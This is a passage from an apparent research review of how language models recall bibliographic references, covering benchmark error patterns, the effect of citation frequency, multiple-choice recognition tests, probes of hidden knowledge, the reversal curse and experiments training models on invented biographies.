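The large share of isolated errors may be weak evidence that models recall fields separately. Many of these entries may only lack an issue number or have a slightly different title format, and neither fault shows that the model forgot anything.

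The figure for wholesale substitution is probably too low, because the AI model that judged doubtful fields labeled some substituted fields as fabricated. In one entry that did count as wholesale substitution, the correct record was a 2016 conference abstract on relapse after kidney surgery in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*. GPT-5 instead returned a paper on a closely related subject from the *International Journal of Urology*, with the same first author and year. The title, venue and DOI counted as substituted, but the judging model labeled the volume, issue and pages fabricated, although they also matched the wrong paper. If it had labeled the title, venue or DOI fabricated too, the entry would have counted as mixed. It never labeled a year or issue number as substituted anywhere in the benchmark.

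An isolated error can be just as hard to classify. Gemini gave pages 539–547 for a 2012 NeurIPS paper on social circles that Rao and Callison-Burch list at pages 548–556. They suggest that the model recalled the paper's length but not its position in the volume. But the wrong range covers the nine pages just before the right one, so it could be the preceding paper's range, or it could come from a version of the proceedings with different page numbers.

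Rao and Callison-Burch compare their clusters with a result from Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which examined 100 fake references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found that every one had more than one kind of fault. This doesn't show how often fields fail together in general, because the sample contained only references that a detection company had already judged to be fake. It left out correct references and probably most of those with a single wrong detail. Ansari's coding scheme also assigned each reference both a primary and a secondary fault.

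### Copied or recalled

The benchmark can show how models store references only if the fields came from memory, and outsiders can't tell whether they did. The models searched the web for 97.4% of entries. The companies' interfaces list the sources a model consulted, but don't show whether it copied a page range from one of them or recalled it. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge this limit, although they also write that models commonly find the right paper and then reconstruct its details from memory.

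GPT-5 wrote 49 entries without searching, all but one for popular papers, and got 85.1% of their fields right, compared with 91.7% for popular papers overall. These entries come closest to a test of memory alone, but there are few of them and GPT-5 chose when not to search.

In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 find 104 computer-science papers from vague descriptions. With web search alone, 6.7% of its entries contained wrong values. When Claude could consult a bibliographic database and then wrote the entries itself, none contained a wrong value, but 36.5% lacked details such as the DOI, volume or pages. Claude apparently copied clean records accurately but incompletely. So when a field is missing in Rao and Callison-Burch's data, the model may have seen it and left it out. A wrong value is more likely to have come from memory or from a confusing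 web page.

A researcher could separate copying from recall by planting false details, such as a wrong page range, in the text that a model's search tool returns. If the model's reference contained the wrong range, the model copied it, and if it contained the true one, the model probably recalled it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses a similar approach for simpler facts, estimating how often each of 31 models gives its memorized answer and how often it gives the one in the supplied text.

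To find out whether models recall a record as a unit, researchers would also have to account for how hard each paper is to recall. Schreiner and Meiser (2022), in *Measuring binding effects in event-based episodic representations*, warn that pooling easy and hard items can create or hide an association. They favor a method that first estimates each person's memory and each question's difficulty, then checks whether the remaining errors cluster within events. Applied to language models, this method would remove the effect of a paper being hard for every model. But some clustering could remain because one model's training data mentioned a paper more often than another's did.

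A better test would use one model without search and vary whether the question identifies the paper by its title, its DOI, or its first author and subject. The researcher would ask for each remaining field in a separate conversation, so that one wrong answer could not lead to another. If the model recalls the record as a unit, a cue that brings back the venue should usually bring back the pages too. If it recalls the fields separately, different cues should work for different fields. The paper's fame would be the same for every cue, but the analysis would have to allow for some cues being weaker for all papers.

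Researchers could also control how a model learns the records. In *Pattern Completion in Multielement Event Engrams*, Horner and Burgess (2014) taught people each event as pairs of elements, with each pair on a separate occasion. People tended to remember or forget the elements of an event together when they had learned every possible pair, but not when the pairs only formed a chain. Because they learned the pairs at different times, this pattern could not be due to paying more attention to some events than others. A similar experiment could train a language model on invented references, with some texts linking every pair of fields and others linking them only in a chain.

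## Training frequency and which parts are recalled

Models recall some papers much better than others, and the most obvious reason is that some papers appear far more often in the training text. Frequency might also explain the errors within a reference, since writers repeat a paper's title in more places than its page range. The evidence is strong for whole papers but much weaker for individual fields, such as the title or page range, because most researchers estimate training frequency from a paper's citation count, which is the same for every field.

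### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how often facts appear in open collections of training text. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, got 25% of trivia questions right when about ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and over 55% when about 10,000 did. People who could see the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

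Predicting whether a model will answer correctly requires counting the documents in which the question and its answer appear together. When they appeared together in fewer than five documents, counts of either one alone no longer predicted whether the model would be right. For references, this suggests that a researcher's fame should matter less than how often their name appears with the paper.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) estimated frequency from Wikipedia page views and reported that larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular of its 14,000 questions, a model with 20 billion weights got 16% right and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Some of the right answers may have been guesses, since a name often reveals a country or nationality.

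Today's largest models recall rare facts better than smaller ones do. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts with more than one documented account. Open models with fewer than 10 billion weights gave a complete answer 5.48% of the time on average, while the best open model with over a trillion did so 52.38% of the time. For scholarly references, *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the recall of 16 models, using each model's size and the amount of training text on a topic, and found that the pattern held across a wider set of 38. Larger models could recall less-cited work. Calderon and colleagues found that a fact's popularity still affects recall in models that have stored nearly all the facts in the test, so rare facts may be hard to retrieve as well as to learn.

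### Author lists and citation counts

Zhong and colleagues ran the largest test of how citation count affects the recall of authors. They took 1.92 million English-language papers from a random sample of a 2019 index and sorted them into 13 citation levels. From each level they selected at most 100 papers in each of eight disciplines, 9,108 in all. They then gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked for its authors. The prompt did not allow "I don't know" as an answer, so assistants that can decline would presumably give fewer wrong names.

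Zhong and colleagues checked whether highly cited papers are more common in training text. They searched the training text of OLMo 2, an open model, for each paper's title together with its first author. They found an average of 0.02 matches for papers with at most two citations and 661 for papers with more than 4,096. However, in every citation group up to 4,096, at least half the papers had no match. Many of the unmatched papers were probably in the text in a slightly different form, because the search was case-sensitive. Capitalizing every word of the titles lowered the average for the most cited group from 661 to 18.

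Google hits also rose with citations, but only after they removed the highest fifth of hit counts at each citation level. A paper called "Is this tragic or comic", for example, had 49.3 million hits and no citations. Citation count is therefore a reasonable guide to which papers are mentioned more often in training text, but not to how many times any one paper is mentioned.

Their error rate counts both added and missing names, so it can overstate how much of a list is wrong. If a model answered "Ho, Jain, Chen" for a paper by Ho, Jain and Abbeel, the rate would be 0.5 (two errors among four distinct names), although only one of the model's three names is wrong.

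For papers with at most two citations, all three models had error rates above 0.98. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, the rate was 0.36 for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table separates the two kinds of error and averages each over the three models.

| Citations | Generated names that were wrong (%) | True authors left out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
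| 5–8 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| 33–64 | 93.2 | 92.3 |
| 129–256 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| 513–1,024 | 70.2 | 68.0 |
| 1,025–2,048 | 58.0 | 56.6 |
| 2,049–4,096 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Over 4,096 | 23.9 | 24.3 |

Most of the improvement comes at citation levels that few papers reach. In the full collection, 98.5% of papers have 256 citations or fewer. If each level were weighted by its share of the collection, about 95% of the names the models gave would be wrong.

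Zhong and colleagues also estimated that each doubling of citations cut the odds of error by 34 to 36%, controlling for discipline, year, title length and number of authors. At that rate, seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, would leave about 5% of the original odds.

A cut that large in the odds of an error can still leave most of the names wrong. At 5–8 citations, 97.5% of the generated names were wrong, which is odds of 39 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.055 gives about 2.1 to 1, or 68% wrong. The actual figure seven levels higher, at 513–1,024 citations, was 70.2%. The effect of citations is steady and large, but the models get so few names right at low citation counts that even several hundred citations don't make an author list reliable.

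GPT-4o's mean error rate also varied by discipline. It was 0.85 in physics and 0.91 in medicine, although the medical papers in the sample had more than twice as many citations on average. Physicists have long posted papers on free preprint servers, so a physics paper may appear in more of the training text than a medical paper with the same number of citations. Zhong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

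### Which authors models recall

The models recalled the first author best. Among answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author in 41.7% and the tenth in 70.5%. The share of names it wrote that were wrong also rose, from 34.2% in first place to 75.5% in tenth. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started lower, at 20.9% and 23.6%, but both reached about 56% by the tenth name.

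Training frequency could cause this decline, since short citations name only the first author and many reference styles cut off long author lists. But the order in which the model writes the names could also cause it, because one wrong name can lead to others. The comparison also mixes different papers, since only papers with at least ten authors have a tenth. Using only papers with ten authors would avoid this mixing.

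Zhong and colleagues found that models recalled last authors no better than those in the middle of the list. In many sciences, the last author heads the group and has published far more than the others, so models should recall last authors better if they favor well-known names. The result fits the earlier finding that how often two names appear together matters more than how often either appears alone.

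Models also list too many authors for papers that have few. For papers with a single author, they wrote 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong. For papers with eleven or more authors, they wrote 10.0 names, of which 7.0 were wrong. The number of names also varied by discipline, averaging 3.1 for single-author papers in medicine, where teams are usual, and 2.1 for those in mathematics, where people often work alone.

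This padding seems to come from general patterns. A model can learn that medical papers have several authors without recalling how many wrote a particular paper, so it fills the extra places with names. Padding also inflates the error rate for short lists. If a paper has one author and a model lists that author plus two others, the error rate is 0.67 even though the model recalled the only true author. As a result, papers with more authors had slightly lower error rates overall.

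### Niimi's two thresholds

Niimi looked for the citation counts at which GPT-4.1's references become reliable. Besides the 68 near misses, the 100 references included 15 that were completely correct and 17 to papers that don't exist. Using 81 references to real papers, Niimi fitted a line to the text similarity between each reference and the true record:

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

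Each doubling of citations adds about 0.06 to the similarity, and the line accounts for 56% of the variation. But a reference can fit the line well and still be mostly wrong. The Switch Transformers paper had 3,143 citations, for which the line predicts a similarity of 0.84. GPT-4.1's entry for it scored 0.864, although only the title was correct.

Niimi then rescaled the similarity scores to run from 0 to 1 and fitted an S-shaped curve, which reaches its midpoint at about 90 citations. Niimi interprets this as the point where GPT-4.1 begins to shift from composing references to recalling them. However, the midpoint is only halfway between the worst and best scores in this sample. The curve also rises very gradually, with no abrupt change near 90. According to its coefficients, it climbs from 0.1 at between one and two citations to 0.9 at about 6,000.

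Niimi believes that near-verbatim recall begins at the second threshold, 1,248 citations. This is the lowest citation count among the references with near-perfect scores, and does not come from the fitted curve, which is only at 0.80 there. A threshold chosen this way doesn't show how often the model failed on papers with more citations. Niimi's examples include errors in references to papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations, and Niimi attributes the last error to confusion with similar papers.

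Such failures must have been common. Niimi scored correct references 2, near misses 1 and nonexistent papers 0, and split the references at the median of 818 citations. The average scores of the two groups, 1.245 and 0.725, imply that 49 references were in the upper group and 51 in the lower. Only 15 references were completely correct, so at least 34 of the 49 in the upper group had an error. Some of these errors may have been as minor as a wrong page number, but the result doesn't fit well with near-verbatim recall above about 1,200 citations.

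Zhong and colleagues' results show no sign of saturation at that level either, with 58% of names still wrong at 1,025–2,048 citations. However, Zhong and colleagues chose the papers they tested, whereas Niimi's sample consists of papers that GPT-4.1 named, which would tend to be ones it recalls well. The little-cited papers in Niimi's sample are therefore probably easier for the model to recall than most papers with so few citations. Any threshold would also depend on the model, since *Predictable Confabulations* found that larger models recall less-cited papers.

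### The order in which fields become reliable

Niimi also compared citation counts with the accuracy of seven fields in the 68 near misses. These are the correlations between the logarithm of a paper's citations and whether each field was right:

| Field | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 |
| Co-authors | 0.57 |
| First author | 0.50 |
| Venue | 0.37 |
| Pages | 0.31 |
| Volume | 0.25 |
| Year | 0.04 |

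Niimi inferred the order in which fields become reliable from plots of accuracy against citations. Correlations don't show how accurate a field is, because a field that was always right would have no correlation with citations. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate from low citation counts upward. Co-authors and venues were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations, and volumes and pages remained unreliable even for highly cited papers. Niimi concluded that models learn the most repeated fields first and leave years "essentially unlearned".

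The early recall of first authors fits Zhong and colleagues' results, and the difficulty with co-authors fits nearly every test so far. The result for years is much less convincing. Niimi's prompt asked for "recent" papers and gave 2023 as the example year. A model that copied the example, or gave older papers later years to make them look recent, would get the year wrong however well it had learned the paper.

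Recent papers are also harder for models to cite correctly. In *GhostCite* (2026), 27.61% of generated references dated 2000 were hallucinated, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. Newer papers have had less time to accumulate mentions, and models may tend to put recent dates on papers they invent.

In other tests, models did recall years. Topaz and colleagues found the year right in 95.8% of verifiable biomedical references. In Chen and colleagues' lists of 15, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got about as many years right as titles. Niimi (2025) also described the data differently in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, noting that partly wrong references tended to have the first author, year and title exactly right.

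The choice of references also weakens the correlation for years. Niimi left out the 15 completely correct references, which were mostly to highly cited papers. When GPT-4.1 gets every other field of a reference to a highly cited paper right, the reference therefore stays in the analysis only if the year is wrong. The same selection affects every field, but it matters most for a field that is often the only one wrong.

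A wrong year often leads to a wrong volume, so some of the errors that Niimi attributes to poorly learned volume numbers may also come from the example year. Rerunning the test with 2015 as the example year and without the word "recent" would show how much the order depends on the prompt.

Results for venues also differ. Niimi found that venues were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, but the best model in Chen and colleagues' test got nearly as many venues right as titles. This may be partly because Niimi asked for the "Name of the academic journal", even though many important computer-science papers appear only at conferences.

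Even if Niimi's order is right, citation counts can't explain it, because a paper's citation count is the same for all its fields, from title to page range. To test Niimi's explanation, a researcher would have to count how often each field appears near the title in the training text and check whether that count predicts which fields the model recalls.

Some researchers have made similar counts for simpler facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared an OLMo model's recall at six stages of training with how often the facts appeared in its training text. Frequency strongly predicted recall, even early in training. *LMEnt* (2025) counted mentions more precisely, including indirect ones, and found that frequency alone did not account for which facts a model learned and forgot. Its model was more accurate on facts whose two entities appeared together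 under their explicit names. The same may be true of co-authors, since every citation to "Fedus et al." adds to the paper's count but leaves out the name Zoph.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts how often something is mentioned under any name separately from how often it is mentioned under one particular name. A paper that people usually call by a nickname could be mentioned very often in training text even though its full title is fairly rare.

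### Where the wrong values come from

Frequency might also affect which wrong value a model gives. *Popular but Wrong* tested this with questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. It measured a person or place's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. When ChatGPT was wrong, its answer was more popular than the right one in about 40 to 70% of cases. In 20 to 40% of cases, its answer appeared with the film, song or player in more Wikipedia articles than the right answer did.

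If a model picked wrong directors at random from the same pool as the right ones, about half of them would be more popular than the right answer. For films and songs, the five open models in the study named a more popular answer in 44 to 64% of their errors, which is not far from chance. In ChatGPT's errors about films, the typical wrong director was less well known than the right one, with a median of 5 language editions against 21.

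For birthplaces, by contrast, the open models' wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones in 69 to 79% of cases, and ChatGPT repeated the same cities so often that only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. The models' accuracy on birthplaces was low, from 4 to 35%. Naming a popular city looks like a sensible guess when a model has no information about the person's birthplace, since more people come from large cities. A model would give the same answer whether it had never learned the birthplace or a more common one had displaced it.

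The second measure is more informative for films and songs. Only 5 to 16% of the open models' wrong answers appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. For four of the five models, the typical wrong answer shared no Wikipedia article with the film or song. A model that confused a film's director with its producer would name someone who often appears with the film, so confusion between people who worked on the same film or song explains only a minority of these errors. The models may still have confused the film with another one.

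Popularity also did little to help models find the right answer. *Popular but Wrong* found that, for films, an answer's popularity had almost no correlation with accuracy after controlling for the subject's popularity and how often the two appeared together. How often they appeared together had a correlation of up to 0.35 with accuracy. For a given number of shared articles, models did better when those articles made up a larger share of the subject's popularity. So a film's director could be harder to recall when much has been written about other aspects of the film. If references work the same way, discussion of a paper's ideas could make the paper famous without making its page numbers any easier to recall.

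The false names in author lists can't yet be traced this way, because Zhong and colleagues didn't check which papers the names might have come from. They did guess each name's ethnicity from the surname, a rough method, and found that the false names had a similar ethnic mix to the literature as a whole. Chinese names made up 17.3% of the false names and 16.2% of the names in the dataset. The mix would be roughly the same whether the model borrowed names from similar papers or put them together from general patterns.

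### Frequency as a cause

Highly cited papers differ from other papers in many ways besides frequency. They are more likely to have well-known authors and to be about subjects that are widely written about, which could help a model guess. Some of the citations that Zhong and colleagues counted in September 2025 also came too late to be in the models' training data.

All three explanations for partial recall predict more errors in references to little-cited papers. A model is less likely to have learned a rare fact, less likely to retrieve it and more likely to replace it with a common one. A correlation between citations and errors therefore can't show which explanation is right. Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice test, and the model often recognized author lists that it had failed to produce, so its weights probably contained at least some of the missing names.

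Kandpal and colleagues tested whether frequency causes recall. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large collection of web text. They then chose 100 trivia questions at each level of frequency, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of these questions, and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many such documents, but hardly changed on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong.

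The deletions removed about 30% of the text, so the second model also had less training, which would lower its accuracy a little on any question. That alone is unlikely to explain a large drop concentrated in the facts that had been common. The experiment is good evidence that a model needs the documents to answer, but Kandpal and colleagues deleted whole documents, including everything else in them about the subject. Their result doesn't show whether a model that had read a paper's title and authors thousands of times would still get its page range wrong if only the page range were rare.

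## Multiple-choice tests of facts a model fails to recall

A wrong co-author or year looks the same whether the right value is missing from the model's weights or stored there but not recalled. Someone has to look up a missing value, but a different question or more reasoning might help the model recall a stored one. One way to tell the two cases apart is to show the model the right answer among wrong ones and see whether it picks the right one.

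### Choosing among four author lists

Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice test on the same 9,108 papers they had used to study citation counts. For each paper, they gave the model the title, the year and four author lists of equal length. One list was correct, and the other three contained random names from the same discipline.

For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o picked the right list about 84% of the time. Blind guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so Zhong and colleagues corrected for chance:

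corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

Corrected for guessing, an accuracy of 0.842 becomes 0.592 / 0.75, or 0.789, and blind guessing scores 0. A model would score 0.789 if it recognized 79 author lists in every 100 and guessed on the other 21, getting about five of those right. When GPT-4o had to write these papers' author lists itself, its accuracy was below 1%.

The gap was even larger for papers with 129–256 citations. GPT-4o wrote the complete, correct list for fewer than 3% of them, but its corrected accuracy at choosing the correct list was 98%.

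Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model has usually stored the authors' names but fails to retrieve them. They compare this with a two-stage account of human memory that the psychologists Anderson and Bower proposed in 1972. To recall something freely, a person first generates candidates and then recognizes the right one. A multiple-choice question supplies the candidates, so only recognition is needed. The comparison has some appeal, because a model that answers directly writes one name and continues, without a separate stage for checking candidates.

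On this account, the gap between choosing and recalling should be small when memory is too weak even for recognition, largest when memory is moderate, and small again when memory is strong. The gap does grow from 78 percentage points for the least-cited papers to 91 points for those with 65–256 citations, then shrinks to 36 points for the most cited. But 78 points is already very large for papers that hardly anyone cites. Either GPT-4o has stored the author lists for most of these papers, or it can often pick the right list without having stored it.

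### Picking the right list without remembering it

A title can suggest what kind of names to expect. For example, a paper on rice farming in Japan probably has Japanese authors. The correct list may also be recognizable without the title, since real co-authors often come from the same country and a random mixture of names usually doesn't look like a team.

Zhong and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two harder sets of wrong lists. For each list in the first set, they replaced one name in the true list with a random name from the discipline. For each list in the second, they kept the first author and replaced one co-author with someone who had written other papers with the first author. The table gives the results as percentages, with the three multiple-choice scores corrected for chance.

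| Citations | Free recall | Random lists | One random name swapped | One collaborator swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9 | 78.9 | 78.2 | 52.8 |
| 17–32 | 3.3 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 65.5 |
| 129–256 | 7.5 | 98.3 | 94.0 | 78.7 |
| 1,025–2,048 | 27.1 | 98.2 | 94.0 | 86.8 |
| Over 4,096 | 64.5 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 94.5 |

Swapping one random name makes it much harder to answer correctly by recognizing a single author, because most of the true authors now appear in several lists. It also removes the contrast between a real team and a random mixture. Yet accuracy hardly changed, partly because nearly a third of the papers in the full collection have a single author, and for those papers the swap produces the same kind of question as before.

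The swaps may also have introduced a clue. Suppose the true authors are Ho, Jain and Abbeel, and the wrong lists are "Chen, Jain, Abbeel", "Ho, Park, Abbeel" and "Ho, Jain, Weber". A model could get the right answer without using the title by picking the most common name in each position. The clue disappears only if all three swaps are in the same position. If the positions were chosen separately at random, that would happen for one in nine three-author papers.

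The collaborator test is better because everyone on the lists plausibly works on the paper's subject. It lowered the score for the least-cited papers from 79% to 53%, so general plausibility probably accounts for a good part of the original score. Even 53% may be too high, because the most common name is still a clue for many papers with three or more authors, and GPT-4o may have learned that two people often publish together without linking either of them to this paper.

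A cleaner test would make all three swaps in the same position and ask every question with and without the title. Only the accuracy that the title adds could come from memory of the paper. Page ranges would suit this test, since nothing in a title suggests that an article starts on page 548 rather than 539.

The results suggest that when a model gets a well-cited paper nearly right but names a wrong co-author, it has often stored the right name and failed to retrieve it. Offering the model a few of the first author's collaborators to choose from might then be enough to correct the error. There is much weaker evidence that the model has stored the right name at all for a paper with two citations.

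### Errors that disappear when the question changes

Rewording a question can also show that a model has stored an answer, without showing the model the answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. The term comes from psychology, where people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know it was Noah. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they called the error a confabulation. If the model never answered correctly but sometimes expressed doubt, they put the case in a separate class.

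With ten rewordings per question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4%, mainly because the model now expressed doubt about most of them.

The share of semantic illusions probably overstates how much the models had stored, because a single right answer is enough for the label. In a typical case, only 13 to 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings did not, on average, make the right answer more probable. This makes accidental hints less likely but doesn't rule out lucky guesses. A model that picked a paper's year at random from ten plausible ones would have a 65% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. A correct page range would be much stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to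 guess one.

The distinction does help predict which errors can be fixed. Methods that use the model's own uncertainty to correct its answers fixed about 30% of semantic illusions but only 4% of confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge fixed about 20% of confabulations. The difference follows partly from the definitions, because an error that persists through many rewordings is bound to be hard to fix. Still, the results suggest repairing a near miss by rewording the question first, then looking up any field that stays wrong.

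Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in any of 13 models, which seems to contradict this. But they compared overall results for two styles of question, and rewording can correct some answers and make others wrong without changing the average. They also used a stricter standard, requiring a model to answer correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts. Changing only the tone of the prompt also seems to have little effect. When Zhong and colleagues made their request for authors more emotional or more authoritative, DeepSeek-R1's mean error rate changed by less than half a percentage point.

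Additional reasoning recovered facts more reliably. In models built to reason before answering, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as encoded but not directly recalled, compared with 5 to 20% of those not encoded. The models also became more consistent, so the gain did not come only from a wider spread of guesses. Some of the improvement in GPT-5.5's references at high reasoning effort may therefore be real recall.

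Reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 percentage points for facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11 points for facts from the most-visited pages. The model had encoded almost as many of the rare facts (94.5%) as of the popular ones (99.5%). Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones.

### Right answers that a model never writes

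Sometimes a model fails to produce an answer in a thousand attempts, even though its internal activity seems to favor that answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing.

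Gekhman and colleagues then measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scored higher. One set of scores used only the probabilities the model assigns to words, including the probability it gives "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The other came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states to separate right answers from wrong ones. The probe's results were on average 40% better than those of the best method based on word probabilities, and the researchers call this difference hidden knowledge. It ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

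One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. In 1,000 attempts, it never wrote "Volvo Buses", the answer on record, but the probe ranked that answer first. This looks like displacement, with the right value still in the weights.

In about 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had never produced it. Some of these cases could be luck. If a model has produced only four different wrong answers, a random ranking has a one-in-five chance of putting the right answer first. The probe may also have learned what correct answers tend to look like, and "Volvo Buses" repeats a word from the question. But the probe's ranking beat the model's own probabilities for every model and every type of question, which would not happen if it were right only by accident.

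If a reference's venue is hidden in this way, generating the reference many times and taking the most frequent venue won't help, because the right one never comes up. Someone has to supply it as a candidate. In Gekhman and colleagues' results, the models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised this to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

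### Facts that a model recalls in only one direction

A model can also fail to recall a stored fact when the question starts with the part that came last in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given a description, the model supplied the name in 96.7% of tests if the training sentences had put the description first, but never if they had put the name first. In the second case, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

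"The Reversal Curse" reports a weaker version of the effect with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The second test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the gap on those pairs was wider than the difference between 79% and 33%. GPT models had no trouble reversing a fact stated in the prompt, so the problem lies in recall from the weights.

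Next-token training can explain why models fail to recall a fact in reverse. A sentence that puts A before B trains the model to predict B from A, but not A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training in one direction leaves the right answer to the reverse question with the same score as every wrong answer. More text doesn't fully solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many presumably appear in only one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) got much better results by also training on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact.

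The gap is smaller in recent models. When Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 on facts it had encoded, it recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning cut the difference from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the association in both directions. But a model could also start from each option and check whether it leads back to the question, using only the direction it learned.

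Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, show that scoring a list of candidate answers can identify facts that models rarely recall. The four open models they tested could rarely name a child when given the parent. Seo and Lim put each of 64 candidate children into the sentence "[child]'s parent is" and measured how probable the parent's name was as the next words. The highest-scoring candidate was a true child for 87.9% of parents. Scoring the children's names after the parent's name, with a correction for how common each name is, found a true child for 74.6%. Without that correction, over 90% of the wrong choices were names with a higher probability on their own than the correct name.

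Training a model to fill in hidden words can improve its answers to reversed questions, but the model still seems to store the two directions as separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this training worked only if the model sometimes had to predict the first item of a fact from the second. Even then, the hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that models fail at reversal partly because they represent the same thing inconsistently.

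Recalling a reference may therefore depend on many one-way links between its fields. Most reference lists put the authors before the title, which trains a model to predict the title from the authors. Zhong and colleagues gave models the title and asked for the authors, so part of the gap they found between recalling the authors and choosing them from options could be a reversal effect. It can't be the whole explanation, because a paper's own first page puts the title before the authors. Court citations fit the same pattern, since the case name comes first and models did much worse when they had to start from the citation.

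The better starting point may also differ from paper to paper. Seo and Lim found that sentences about a parent and child worked better when they started with whichever of the two was notable. If references behave similarly, the title would be the better cue for a famous paper by little-known authors, while a famous researcher's name might be the better cue for one of their minor papers.

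## Experiments that control what the model reads

Tests of a finished model can show that it has stored a fact it fails to recall, but not how it came to store the fact that way. To learn that, researchers need to know how often the model read the fact, in what words and in what order. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that this is hard to estimate even with full access to the training data. Many researchers therefore train models on invented facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease." They can then control how often the model reads each fact, how much the wording varies and how much two facts have in common.

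### Biographies that a model memorizes but can't use

Most of these experiments follow the method of Allen-Zhu and Li (2023). In *Physics of Language Models*, they invented 100,000 people and gave each one six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. A program chose the first five independently and at random, from lists of, for example, 300 universities and 263 companies. The sixth was always the city of the company's headquarters. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

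Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model with 124 million weights only on these biographies, which it read 540 times. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. The model had read the biographies of the people in the test but had never seen a question about them.

The model had memorized the biographies almost perfectly. When it reread one, it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly over 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It got 33% of birth dates right, so it averaged about 5% on the other five attributes. A model more than five times as large, which read the biographies 1,350 times, also failed.

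Varying the biographies made a large difference:

| What the model read about each person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography, with the attributes in the same order for everyone | 9.7 |
| One biography, with the sentences in random order | 4.4 |
| Five differently worded biographies in the same order | 41 |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five differently worded biographies in random orders | 96.6 |

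To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li took the model's hidden state just before each attribute in a biography and trained probes to predict all six attributes from it. If the model had linked the employer to the person, a probe should find the employer as soon as the model has read the name. When the training data had one biography per person, with the attributes in a fixed order, the probe got the employer right only about 2% of the time until the word just before it, where it was almost perfect. The model had in effect learned that someone born on October 2, 1996, who grew up in Princeton and studied communications at MIT, works for Meta. It needed all of that text to recall the employer, but a question contains only the name. When the training data had five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes could find nearly every attribute from the name alone.

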